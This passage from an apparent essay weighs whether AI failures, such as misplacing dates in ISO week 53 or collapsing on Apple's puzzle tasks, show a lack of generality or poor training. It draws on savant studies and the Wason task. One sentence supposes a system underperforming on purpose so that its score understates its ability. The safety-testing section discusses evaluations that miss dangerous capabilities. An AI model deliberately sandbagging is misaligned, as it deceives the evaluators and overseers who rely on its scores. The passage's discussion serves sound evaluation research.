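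The calendar makes this problem worse. Week 53 is so rare that an explanation could account for 99 per cent of a model's answers and still fail on every date in that week. A tester would have to run the causal tests separately on the boundary cases, including those the model gets wrong. If a model gives Tuesday for 1 March 2100, for example, the tester could look for activations that distinguish leap years from ordinary years and see which group 2100 falls into. If changing only those activations turned the answer into Monday, which is correct, the model's method of counting would be sound and its mistake would be treating 2100 as a leap year.

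These experiments also examine only a single answer, given immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning spreads the work over hundreds of words, each depending on the ones before it. Knowing how it produces one word would explain only a small part of how it reached its answer.

### Is a complete patchwork a rule?

A developer could keep adding pieces to a patchwork until no gaps were left. Printed perpetual calendars are a little like this. They contain 14 yearly calendars, one for each kind of year, and an index that shows which one to use for each year. Anyone who uses a perpetual calendar correctly will get every weekday right for the years in the index, which is enough for someone who only needs those weekdays.

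A rule can also have several pieces, as the leap-year rule does with its exceptions, without being a patchwork. It is more useful to ask how many instances each piece covers than whether there are pieces. Claude's method for last digits needs at most 100 pairs of digits, which work for whole numbers of any length. A table of weekdays for the 400-year cycle needs 146,097 entries, one for each date.

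This affects how much a tester can learn from a few questions. There are 81 sums of a two-digit number ending in 6 and a two-digit number ending in 9, in that order. If Claude uses the same piece for the last digit of all of them, seeing it work once is evidence about the other 80. But a correct entry in a table of dates is evidence about only that date, so the tester can establish that the table is complete only by checking all of it. With a single mechanism, a few causal tests might show that it handles a whole group of instances.

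A formula is also easier to extend and revise than a stored table. An index that ends in 2399 has no entry for 2400, but a formula still works. If the ISO moved the start of the week to Sunday, a programmer could update the rule for week numbers in a few lines, but would have to replace the answers for a large share of the dates in a stored table.

However, a rule is not always safer than a table. A wrong table entry gives a wrong answer for only one date, while a wrong step in a procedure, such as a missing exception for 2100, can give wrong answers for every date that depends on it. Correcting that step may then fix them all.

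## Does failure show a lack of generality or poor training?

A table with a wrong entry and a rule with a wrong step can give the same wrong answer. If a system puts 1 January 2027 in week 1, that error alone doesn't reveal which of the two produced it. It therefore doesn't show that the system lacks generality or that its developers trained it poorly. Each conclusion needs further premises, which lead to different predictions about what would correct the error.

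### The case that the system is not general

The first verdict comes from a short argument:

1. A system that grasps a task can do every instance of it.
2. This system can't place dates in week 53.
3. Therefore it doesn't grasp how weeks work, and its correct answers for other dates come from something narrower.

Philosophers have defended claims close to the first premise. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, so ordinary speakers must know the words and how to combine them. By the same reasoning, a system that places 1 January 2026 correctly and 1 January 2027 wrongly is using something like a phrase book.

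Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is a similar condition on thinking. If someone can think that Anna is tall and knows what it is to be hungry, they must be able to think that Anna is hungry.

But Evans's constraint is about which thoughts someone can have, not whether those thoughts are true. A system that puts 1 January 2027 in the wrong week may still have understood the question. The first premise also has to assume that anyone who understands a task gets it right. This is too strong, because people who know how to add sometimes forget to carry. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often compare machines to an inflated view of human ability, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation".

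A more reasonable premise would allow for slips and other obstacles. The second premise then needs more support, because a wrong answer no longer shows that the system can't do the instance.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument also doesn't rule out improvement through better training. They accepted that a neural network could be systematic, but objected that nothing in its design guaranteed this. Lake and Baroni's later network supports both points. After the right kind of training, it could interpret new "jump" commands, but it still failed when the correct answers were longer than any it had been trained on.

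### The case that the training was poor

The second verdict also depends on several premises:

1. A system of this kind can learn the Thursday rule.
2. Its training gave it too little reason to do so, for instance because week 53 hardly ever came up.
3. With better examples, it would have learned the rule.
4. Therefore its failure is due to its training and not to a limit on what such systems can do.

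Poor training is clearly the fairer explanation in some cases. If a system has seen only the weeks of 2021 to 2025, its examples don't show that any year has 53 weeks, and a person with the same examples might make the same mistake. Many of the training experiments also turned failure into success by changing only the examples.

However, the third premise means little unless it specifies what the new examples would correct. Enough data would fix almost any failure, since even a lookup table can be completed by adding entries. The examples support a verdict of poor training only if they also correct the system's answers for dates they don't include. Someone who blames the training should also say beforehand which examples would help and roughly how many. Otherwise they can blame every new failure on inadequate data.

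The second premise is doubtful for large language models, because explanations of ISO weeks are easy to find in ordinary text. A model that can state the Thursday rule but doesn't apply it already has the information. It may need practice applying the rule, but a person would probably need much less.

The first premise can be false too. Power and colleagues' networks never learned one short formula, even from 95 per cent of its table.

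### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, which is what people know about their language, from *performance*, which is how they use it on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped but still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

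Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing the obstacle. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Researchers showed babies objects that rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which showed that they did know something about gravity.

Removing the obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their mouths and throats can't produce the sounds, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that we can be more confident chimpanzees lack the ability for language.

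AI systems face obstacles of their own. A model may misread a date that its tokeniser has split awkwardly, or it may have to answer without writing out its working. A system could also underperform deliberately, in which case its score would understate its ability.

Sometimes a model fails because the test is flawed. A comment on the 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes two strange questions from Natural Plan, a benchmark about planning trips and meetings. One asks for a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik. That adds up to 16 days, so the trip is possible only if a day of travel counts for both cities. The question is ambiguous, and a model could reasonably call the trip impossible. A correct plan shouldn't match the stored answer to the other question, which relies on a journey time the question doesn't give and leaves out one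 of the people the traveller has to meet.

### Matching the failure to a repair

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors and a different repair.

| Explanation | Errors to expect | What should repair them |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a patchwork | Wrong on unfamiliar kinds of date, with no single mistake behind the answers | Broader training data, but only for the kinds of date it includes |
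| The system has a rule with a missing or wrong step | Wrong in the same way on every date that depends on the step | A few examples, which also correct dates they don't include |
| The system has too little room to work | More errors on questions with more steps, and often different answers when asked again | More reasoning time or a code tool |
| The system misreads the question | Errors that depend on the format, on easy dates as well as hard ones | Clearer input, such as another date format |
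| The question is ambiguous | Answers that are right on another reading | A question that states the convention |
| The answer key is wrong | Several good systems give the same "wrong" answer | A corrected key |

It makes sense to try the quickest repairs first, since checking the answer key and rewording the question take minutes, while retraining a model could take weeks. The tester should also change only one thing at a time, because a model that succeeds with both clearer input and more time may have needed only one of them.

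Giving a model a code tool is a poor way to tell whether it failed from a lack of generality or from poor training. The tool can make up for almost any weakness in date arithmetic, as it did when GPT-4o converted dates between calendars.

It also matters whether the examples are given in a prompt or used for fine-tuning. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so if a few of them correct its answers across the whole calendar, the weights already contained most of what the task requires. If the same improvement comes from fine-tuning, which changes the weights, the model may have learned something new.

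### A system that fails only in week 53

Suppose a system assigns every date in the 400-year cycle to the correct week except those in week 53, which it always puts in week 1 of the next year. It would put both Monday 28 December 2026 and Monday 4 January 2027 in week 1 of 2027, although they are a week apart.

Most of the explanations in the table don't fit. If the system were misreading dates, it would also make mistakes in June. Dates in week 53 take no more work than dates in week 52, so a lack of time would affect both. The system can't be using the common American convention, since it would then put 4 January 2027 in week 2. The tester can rule out a faulty answer key by checking that two independent programs give the same answers.

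The two remaining explanations are that the system's method lacks a step or that it learned separate cases and missed some. The system might find the first week of each year correctly and count from there, but start again at 1 after week 52. Or it might have learned the weeks around New Year case by case, without learning week 53. The missing step is more likely, because the system makes the same mistake in all 71 long years. If it had learned case by case, we would expect it to get a few well-documented years right, such as 2020.

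A small experiment could provide better evidence. Of the 71 long years, 44 are ordinary years that begin on a Thursday, 13 are leap years that begin on a Thursday, and 14 are leap years that begin on a Wednesday. The tester fine-tunes the system on week 53 from ten of the ordinary years, then asks about the other 61 long years.

If the system was only missing a step, it should now get nearly all 61 right. If it has a patchwork, it may improve only on the ten years it was shown, or it may improve on the 34 remaining ordinary years but not on the leap years. The tester should also check that the system hasn't started assigning week 53 to dates that belong in other weeks. For example, it should still put Monday 3 January 2028 in week 1 of 2028.

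### Apple's four puzzles

Real failures are harder to diagnose, as a dispute that began in June 2025 shows. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models larger and larger versions of four puzzles. Several of the researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
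- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap places along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The puzzle's rules stay the same at every size, so a model with a method for solving it should be able to solve larger versions. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

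The models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles were large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi it began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and in River Crossing at only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as they neared the point of collapse. Giving them a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference.

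Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the class of models they tested had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Did the models run out of space?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the study had confused failure to reason with limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi answer with n discs takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the paper's writing.

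But listing the moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long. He cites one model that wrote it would stop for this reason.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. This is a good answer to the objection about length, because making an illegal move is different from abbreviating the solution.

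In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so the length of a single answer was not the main problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving back and forth without making progress.

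### Impossible crossings

Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles, but pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

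Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle that the earlier models had failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it could also get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but not difficult. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, and the travellers repeat this until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. Nobody leaves their partner, so no one can break the rule about agents. In a boat for three, two pairs can't travel together, so the player has to plan which people to separate.

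The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle depends on how quickly the solution grows, how many moves are available, and how local the effect of each move is.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. This fits poorly with their talk of fundamental barriers, because it would mean that the failure came from poor training.

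The Blocks World prompt may also have contributed to failures, because it asked for the fewest possible moves even though the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a reasonably short one, so a model that followed the instructions could have wasted effort looking for the shortest.

One follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), avoids both of Lawsen's main objections by using only the Tower of Hanoi, with no more than eight discs.

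### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy, but admits he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that a teacher learns nothing from an integration exam if the students let software do the integrating.

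This is a fair point about reasoning, but it also suggests that the models had already learned a method. Giving them a step-by-step method didn't help, which suggests the same, since instructions add little when a model has already learned the method they describe.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that the models had the right method but failed to carry it out. The researchers gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first total right, but without written reasoning, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

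A small error rate per move can make a model's success rate collapse suddenly as a task gets longer. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it completes *L* moves without a mistake with probability *p*ᴸ. A model that makes the right move 99.73 per cent of the time, however many discs there are, solves the Tower of Hanoi with five discs in 92 per cent of attempts, with eight discs in 50 per cent, and with ten in only 6 per cent.

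A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. At a constant rate, a model that typically makes its first mistake around move 40 would be wrong on roughly one move in 40. It would then solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 46 per cent), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with 10. The chance of a wrong move seems to rise with the number of discs.

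Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rise during a task partly because earlier mistakes lead to later ones. Models without written reasoning made more mistakes when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the models' earlier answers. But this can't explain a model's first mistake, and reasoning models weren't affected.

Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token, and it still collapsed. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but not an accumulation of errors, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

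Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't distinguish slips from the lack of a general method either, because Gemini still had to get all 255 moves right. A better test would show a model hundreds of separate positions from the eight-disc solution and ask for one move from each. If the model were right 99.7 per cent of the time, its failures on the whole puzzle would mostly be slips. If it were much less accurate than with five discs, it would lack a method that works at every size.

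### How later models do

Later models can carry out much longer tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' test of running totals, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps at once without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. That is more than the 2,047 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 discs, although adding a number is a different kind of step from moving a disc.

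*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro does well on Blocks World. The model's reasoning also grew longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in the Apple study wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, but average scores fell sharply at higher levels. The researchers argue that a model with a real method should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. However, the formula *p*ᴸ, which they give in the paper, predicts a sharp collapse even for a model that uses the right method but occasionally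 slips.

The test itself may also explain some of their results. Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro passed the easiest level of Sudoku, and no model passed a harder one, although all six solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube. The prompt gave each Sudoku as a string of 81 characters, so the models may have had trouble reading the grid. In Checker Jumping, the marking program accepts jumps over a checker of either colour, though the rules allow only jumps over the opposite colour.

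The results don't suggest a single limit that all models share. GPT-5 Pro had the highest overall score but failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Can both verdicts be true?

A failure can show both poor training and a lack of generality. A system trained only on the years 2021 to 2025 that gives every year 52 weeks was poorly trained, and as a result it can't handle the calendar in general.

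The two explanations conflict if a general system is one that learns easily, a view close to Chollet's. An office worker who had never heard of week 53 would probably need it explained only once. If a system needs thousands of examples to correct the same mistake, that is evidence that it isn't a general learner, even if it makes no mistakes afterwards.

Defenders of the second verdict can reply that training is part of building the system, so a long training makes it expensive but no less general once it is finished. We don't judge a calculator by what it could do when it was half-built, and the office worker also spent years at school before anyone explained week 53.

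This reply is convincing only if the training eventually ends. If users keep finding new gaps and developers have to train the system again for each one, the developers are supplying the generality by noticing each gap and working out how to fill it. If training on week 53 also corrected the system's mistakes about 2100, which is not a leap year, we would have more reason to think that the system was learning how the calendar works.

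Language models complicate the question because they can also learn within a conversation. If a user explains week 53, the model may quickly correct its mistake, as a general learner would, and answer correctly until the conversation ends. But the model's weights stay the same, so the next user may see the old mistake.

A tester could measure how much help a system needs instead of choosing a verdict. In the week 53 experiment, this would be the number of long years the tester has to show the system before it gets 95 per cent of the others right. If one system needed a single example and another needed 60, both would then be able to handle the calendar, but the first would be a much better learner.

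### What failure means for safety testing

Safety evaluators face the same problem when they test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A model that fails on a sample of tasks may succeed with more time, better tools or a few examples, and someone who wants to misuse it can supply all of these. Evaluators should try them before reporting that a model lacks an ability. If the model still fails, the evidence that it lacks the ability is much stronger, as it was when the chimpanzee Nim failed to learn grammar even in sign language.

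Failures can also mislead people about what later models will do. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* asked whether language models were fundamentally incapable of general reasoning. If so, dangerous AI would need at least one more breakthrough and would probably take longer to arrive. One main piece of evidence was that models did badly at rearranging blocks, especially when researchers disguised the problem with unfamiliar words. A few months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and a note added to the article said this should make readers significantly more inclined to think that such models can reason generally.

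Good behaviour on a sample doesn't show that a model will behave well in every case. If a model behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is 0.3 per cent by the rule of three. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean 3,000 bad ones. The limit also applies only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. The CoinRun agents seemed to be pursuing the coin on thousands of levels, but not after researchers moved it.

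When a developer finds bad behaviour and trains the model on those cases, the behaviour may disappear from the test but persist elsewhere. The week 53 experiment suggests a way to check. The developer can train the model on some kinds of case and test whether its behaviour also improves on kinds left out of the training.

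## Do people handle every instance?

Most adults would do badly on these calendar tests if they had to answer at once and without a calendar, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. If asked for the weekday of Christmas Day 2287, they could only guess, and they would be right about one time in seven.

Defenders of AI systems can therefore reply that if failing on some instances of a task showed a lack of general intelligence, people would lack it too, so a model's failure in week 53 can't show that the model lacks it. This human-parity reply works well against an argument that relies on failure alone, but less well against a critic who thinks that people fail differently, for instance because they usually know when they are guessing.

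### George and Charlie

A few people, called calendar savants by researchers, can name the weekday of a distant date almost instantly. Many of them are autistic or have learning disabilities. Some papers use the older term, "idiot savant", in their titles.

*Identical Twin-"Idiot Savants"-Calendar Calculators* (Horwitz, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1965) describes 24-year-old twins, George and Charlie, whose IQs tested between 60 and 70. Charlie was completely accurate only for the twentieth century, but George had a range of at least 6,000 years. He knew, for example, that 15 February 2002 would be a Friday. Yet the twins might answer 8 when asked for 3 × 6. The researchers thought George's range was too wide for memory and his answers too quick for a formula, and admitted they had no better explanation.

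Horwitz then worked with two statisticians on a more systematic test. They asked each twin for the weekdays of about 300 dates (Horwitz, Deming and Winter, 1969, *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants, Experts with the Calendar*). The table combines some of the paper's ranges of years.

| Years | George, right answers | Charlie, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1499 | 12 of 13 | 0 of 6 |
| 1600–1699 | 58 of 59 | 13 of 49 |
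| 1800–1899 | 39 of 41 | 25 of 45 |
| 1900–1999 | 13 of 13 | 49 of 51 |
| 2000–2299 | 96 of 97 | 7 of 78 |
| 2300–40399 | 74 of 79 | 3 of 62 |

A test using only twentieth-century dates would have made the twins look equally good. On dates outside that century, Charlie often did worse than chance, because he said "Sunday" whenever he didn't know and the researchers had deliberately chosen few dates that fell on a Sunday.

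George was right 97 per cent of the time. At first he failed on years such as 32011, but he got them right once the researchers wrote the year on a card, so he had probably misheard the question.

Horwitz and his co-authors concluded that both twins began by memorising a calendar. In their account, George eventually learned a whole 400-year cycle, and handled any other year by subtracting multiples of 400 to reach a year he knew. Charlie learned about 200 years and did not use the cycle, so he had no rule for extending what he knew to other years.

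The direct evidence for George's method is weak. He agreed that he subtracted 400s, but only in answer to leading questions, and he couldn't say how many times 400 goes into 3150. His accuracy in remote years is much better evidence. The researchers could also have tested him on dates 400 years away from the ones he got wrong. If he had misremembered part of the cycle, he should have made the same mistakes again.

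Because the twins were identical, the difference in their coverage may be due more to training than to any difference in what they could have learned. George spent hours with an almanac from the age of six, while Charlie showed no interest in dates until he was about nine. But George's practice did little for his other abilities. He could name the weekday of nearly any date but could not do simple multiplication.

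### Separating memory from calculation

Later researchers looked for signs of calculation in how long savants took to answer. In *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, O'Connor and Hermelin (1984) tested eight savants in 1983 on dates from five years between 1963 and 1993. They gave correct answers fastest for dates in 1983. Slower answers for other years could mean the savants were calculating, but they might have practised the current year more.

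Priming offers a more specific test. In an ordinary year, March and November begin on the same weekday. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reports that savants give the weekday of 1 November faster just after a question about 1 March than after one about 1 September. This suggests that they connect March and November. But 1 March and 1 November also have the same answer, and people may be quicker to repeat a word they have just said. A tester could check this by asking about 6 September 2026 before 1 November 2026. Both dates are Sundays, but the two months begin on different weekdays.

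Matching years provide similar evidence. The calendar repeats every 28 years unless a leap day is skipped in between. Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012), in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, asked seven savants to memorise lists of eight dates. The savants recalled 6.3 dates on average when the dates were 28 years apart, but only about four when the gaps were 11 or 17 years. The dates in each list shared a weekday, so weekdays can't explain the difference. The savants showed no such benefit with a list of Easter Sundays, which don't follow the ordinary calendar.

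The 28-year rule also fails in some cases. A savant who used it to get from 2090 to 2118 would be wrong, because 2100 has no leap day. George got all 42 of his dates in the 2100s right, so he must have been using a better method than counting in 28s.

Some savants seem to rely almost entirely on memory. In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire (2007) tested a boy, DG, and a man in his thirties, RN, on more than a thousand dates each. DG got 82 per cent right for 1993 to 1998, taking 4.6 seconds on average. RN got 78 per cent right for 1971 to 1999, taking 5.5 seconds on average, but only 16.5 per cent for 2008 to 2020, which is close to guessing.

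The years RN knew included all 14 possible yearly calendars, so he had memorised every calendar he needed for 2008 to 2020. He apparently never noticed that he could reuse them. His knowledge was uneven even within his best years. He answered 58 per cent of questions correctly for May, June and July, and 85 per cent for the other months.

Kennedy and Squire also checked whether DG counted from dates he knew especially well. He was right 96 per cent of the time for the first of the month and 81 per cent for other days. If he had been counting from the first, he should have been slower and less accurate for later days, but he wasn't.

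Brain scans have given mixed results. Heavey and colleagues mention one savant whose scan showed activity in circuits that people normally use to retrieve memories. Richard Cowan and Chris Frith scanned two savants for *Do calendrical savants use calculation to answer date questions?* (2009). They found that parts of the parietal cortex, a region near the top and back of the brain, were active during both date questions and mental arithmetic, and became more active for remote years. They concluded that savants' skills come from intensive practice at calculation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they scanned only two savants, and one moved too much for the arithmetic scan to be usable. It also needn't conflict with the other scan, since savants as different as George and RN probably use different methods.

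The skill is also somewhat related to general ability. O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, studied ten savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs tended to be more accurate and to know more of the calendar's regularities.

### Learning a method

People without a disability occasionally have the skill too. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* mentions the mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway, and suggests that most people lack the skill because they have no interest in acquiring it.

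Someone using Conway's Doomsday rule has little to memorise. In any year, 4 April, 6 June, 8 August, 10 October and 12 December all fall on the same weekday, which Conway called the year's doomsday. Doomsday is a Tuesday in 2000, a Sunday in 2100, a Friday in 2200 and a Wednesday in 2300, and the pattern then repeats. Doomsday moves forward one weekday each year, or two in a leap year.

From 2200 to 2287, doomsday moves forward 87 days plus 21 for the leap years, a total of 108 days, or 15 weeks and three days. Doomsday in 2200 is a Friday, so in 2287 it is a Monday. 12 December 2287 is therefore a Monday, as is 26 December, so Christmas Day is a Sunday.

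A practised person can be as good as a savant at calendar calculation. In *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*, Budge reports tests of a Princeton mathematics professor, identified only as JC, who had devised his own method as a teenager. He was faster than all but one of six savants on twentieth-century dates, and beat all six on dates from 2079 to 2099. He was less good at working backwards. He struggled to name years in which 1 March is a Wednesday, while the better savants could list them in order.

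Beginners make more mistakes. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* also describes an experiment that taught calendar rules to autistic people with and without savant skills, and to people who were neither autistic nor savants. Participants reached about 75 per cent accuracy after 35 minutes. This is roughly what we would expect from people who know a method but sometimes slip. A beginner who gets each of five steps right 95 per cent of the time will get about 77 per cent of the answers right.

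This supports the human-parity reply, because someone who has just learned a rule that works for every date may still get a quarter of the answers wrong. A tester who demands near-perfect accuracy from a model without tools is setting a standard that most people couldn't meet after a short lesson.

### The Wason card task

Working out weekdays is an unfamiliar task for most people, but they use the word "if" every day. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a simple test of how people reason with it. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

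The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4 instead, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Usually only about one person in ten gets it right.

People do far better with some familiar rules. In *The elusive thematic-materials effect in Wason's selection task* (1982), Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards each showed one person's drink or age (beer, Coke, 22 and 16). Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the abstract version.

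If a language model solved the beer problem but failed the version with letters and numbers, critics might well say that it had memorised something about bars and didn't understand "if". By the same reasoning, most of the students didn't understand "if" either. However, the two versions also set different tasks. The version with letters and numbers asks whether a rule is true, while the beer problem asks who is breaking a rule that everyone accepts. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the improvement on the beer problem comes from familiarity and how much from the change of task.

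Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same problems in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. In some problems, they had to judge whether an argument was valid. For example, "All birds have lungs, parrots have lungs, so parrots are birds" is invalid but tempting to accept because its conclusion is true. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logic. On the Wason task, though, people did much worse than the large models and made different kinds of error.

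So sensitivity to content doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. The differences in their errors matter, because two groups with the same average score could fail for different reasons.

It would also be unfair to compare a model's score for whole families with a person's score for single answers. If errors were independent, a human rater who matched the 90.8 per cent average on Humanity's First Exam would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 21 per cent of the time (0.908¹⁶). Real raters would probably do better, since they would remember their earlier answers.

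### Guessing, looking it up and learning

The human-parity reply leaves out what people can do when they realize they don't know an answer. Someone who can't give the weekday for a date in 2287 will usually say so, and can then look it up or learn how to calculate it. Researchers have tested each of these abilities in some AI systems, though mostly not in the leading models of late 2026.

Kennedy and Squire measured how well DG knew when he was guessing. When they asked him about dates in an unidentified year, he got 14 per cent right and gave an average confidence rating of 1.0. After he had seen one month of that year's calendar for one second, he got 94 per cent right and his rating rose to 5.0. By contrast, people who choose the wrong cards in the Wason task often feel sure that they are right.

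In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate quite well the probability that their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions were less reliable on new kinds of task. Week 53 could be a problem like this, since a model may handle most dates well and have no sign that dates in that week are different.

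Looking things up is easier to measure, and GPT-4o's success at converting dates with code shows that a model with the right tool can do what a person does with a calendar. There is less evidence about learning a rule from a few examples and applying it to any year. Eight worked examples improved some models' answers to everyday date questions, but that test didn't compare near years with distant ones.

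Another of Kennedy and Squire's tasks would also be a good test for a language model. They told each savant the weekdays of two dates in an unnamed year, then asked for the weekdays of other dates in the same year. Two well-chosen dates are enough to identify one of the 14 yearly calendars. DG answered 78 of 79 questions correctly, and when the researchers gave him two dates that could never occur in the same year, he eventually noticed. RN got 11 of 60 right, little better than chance, although he too knew the calendars he needed. A model couldn't just recall the answers, because the questions don't name a year.

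## How much failure is compatible with general intelligence?

Nobody can handle every instance of every task, so most definitions of general intelligence allow some failure. They differ on which failures matter. A system that misplaces every date in week 53 could be generally intelligent on some definitions and not on others.

### Learning efficiently

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so the most important thing about a failure is how much help the system needs to correct it. He considers skill itself weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like. They can write the solution into the system, as the programmers of a chess computer do, or supply so many examples that the system seldom meets anything unfamiliar.

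His extreme example is a table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and responds to a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling a situation unlike any it had stored.

OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play, had a similar weakness. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

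Skill is better evidence of general intelligence in people than in AI systems. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also have helped them learn many other things.

Chollet turns this idea into a formula. For each task, a system earns

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The *value* is how much we care about the task. *Priors* are how much of the solution the system contains before training, and *experience* is how much relevant new information it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the full solution goes beyond the simplest one that fits the training examples. Chollet averages the result over the possible courses of training, then over the tasks in a chosen range.

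He measures the amount of information in a solution by the length of the shortest program that produces it, written *H*. Generalisation difficulty is then

*H*(full solution, given the training solution and the initial system) / *H*(full solution).

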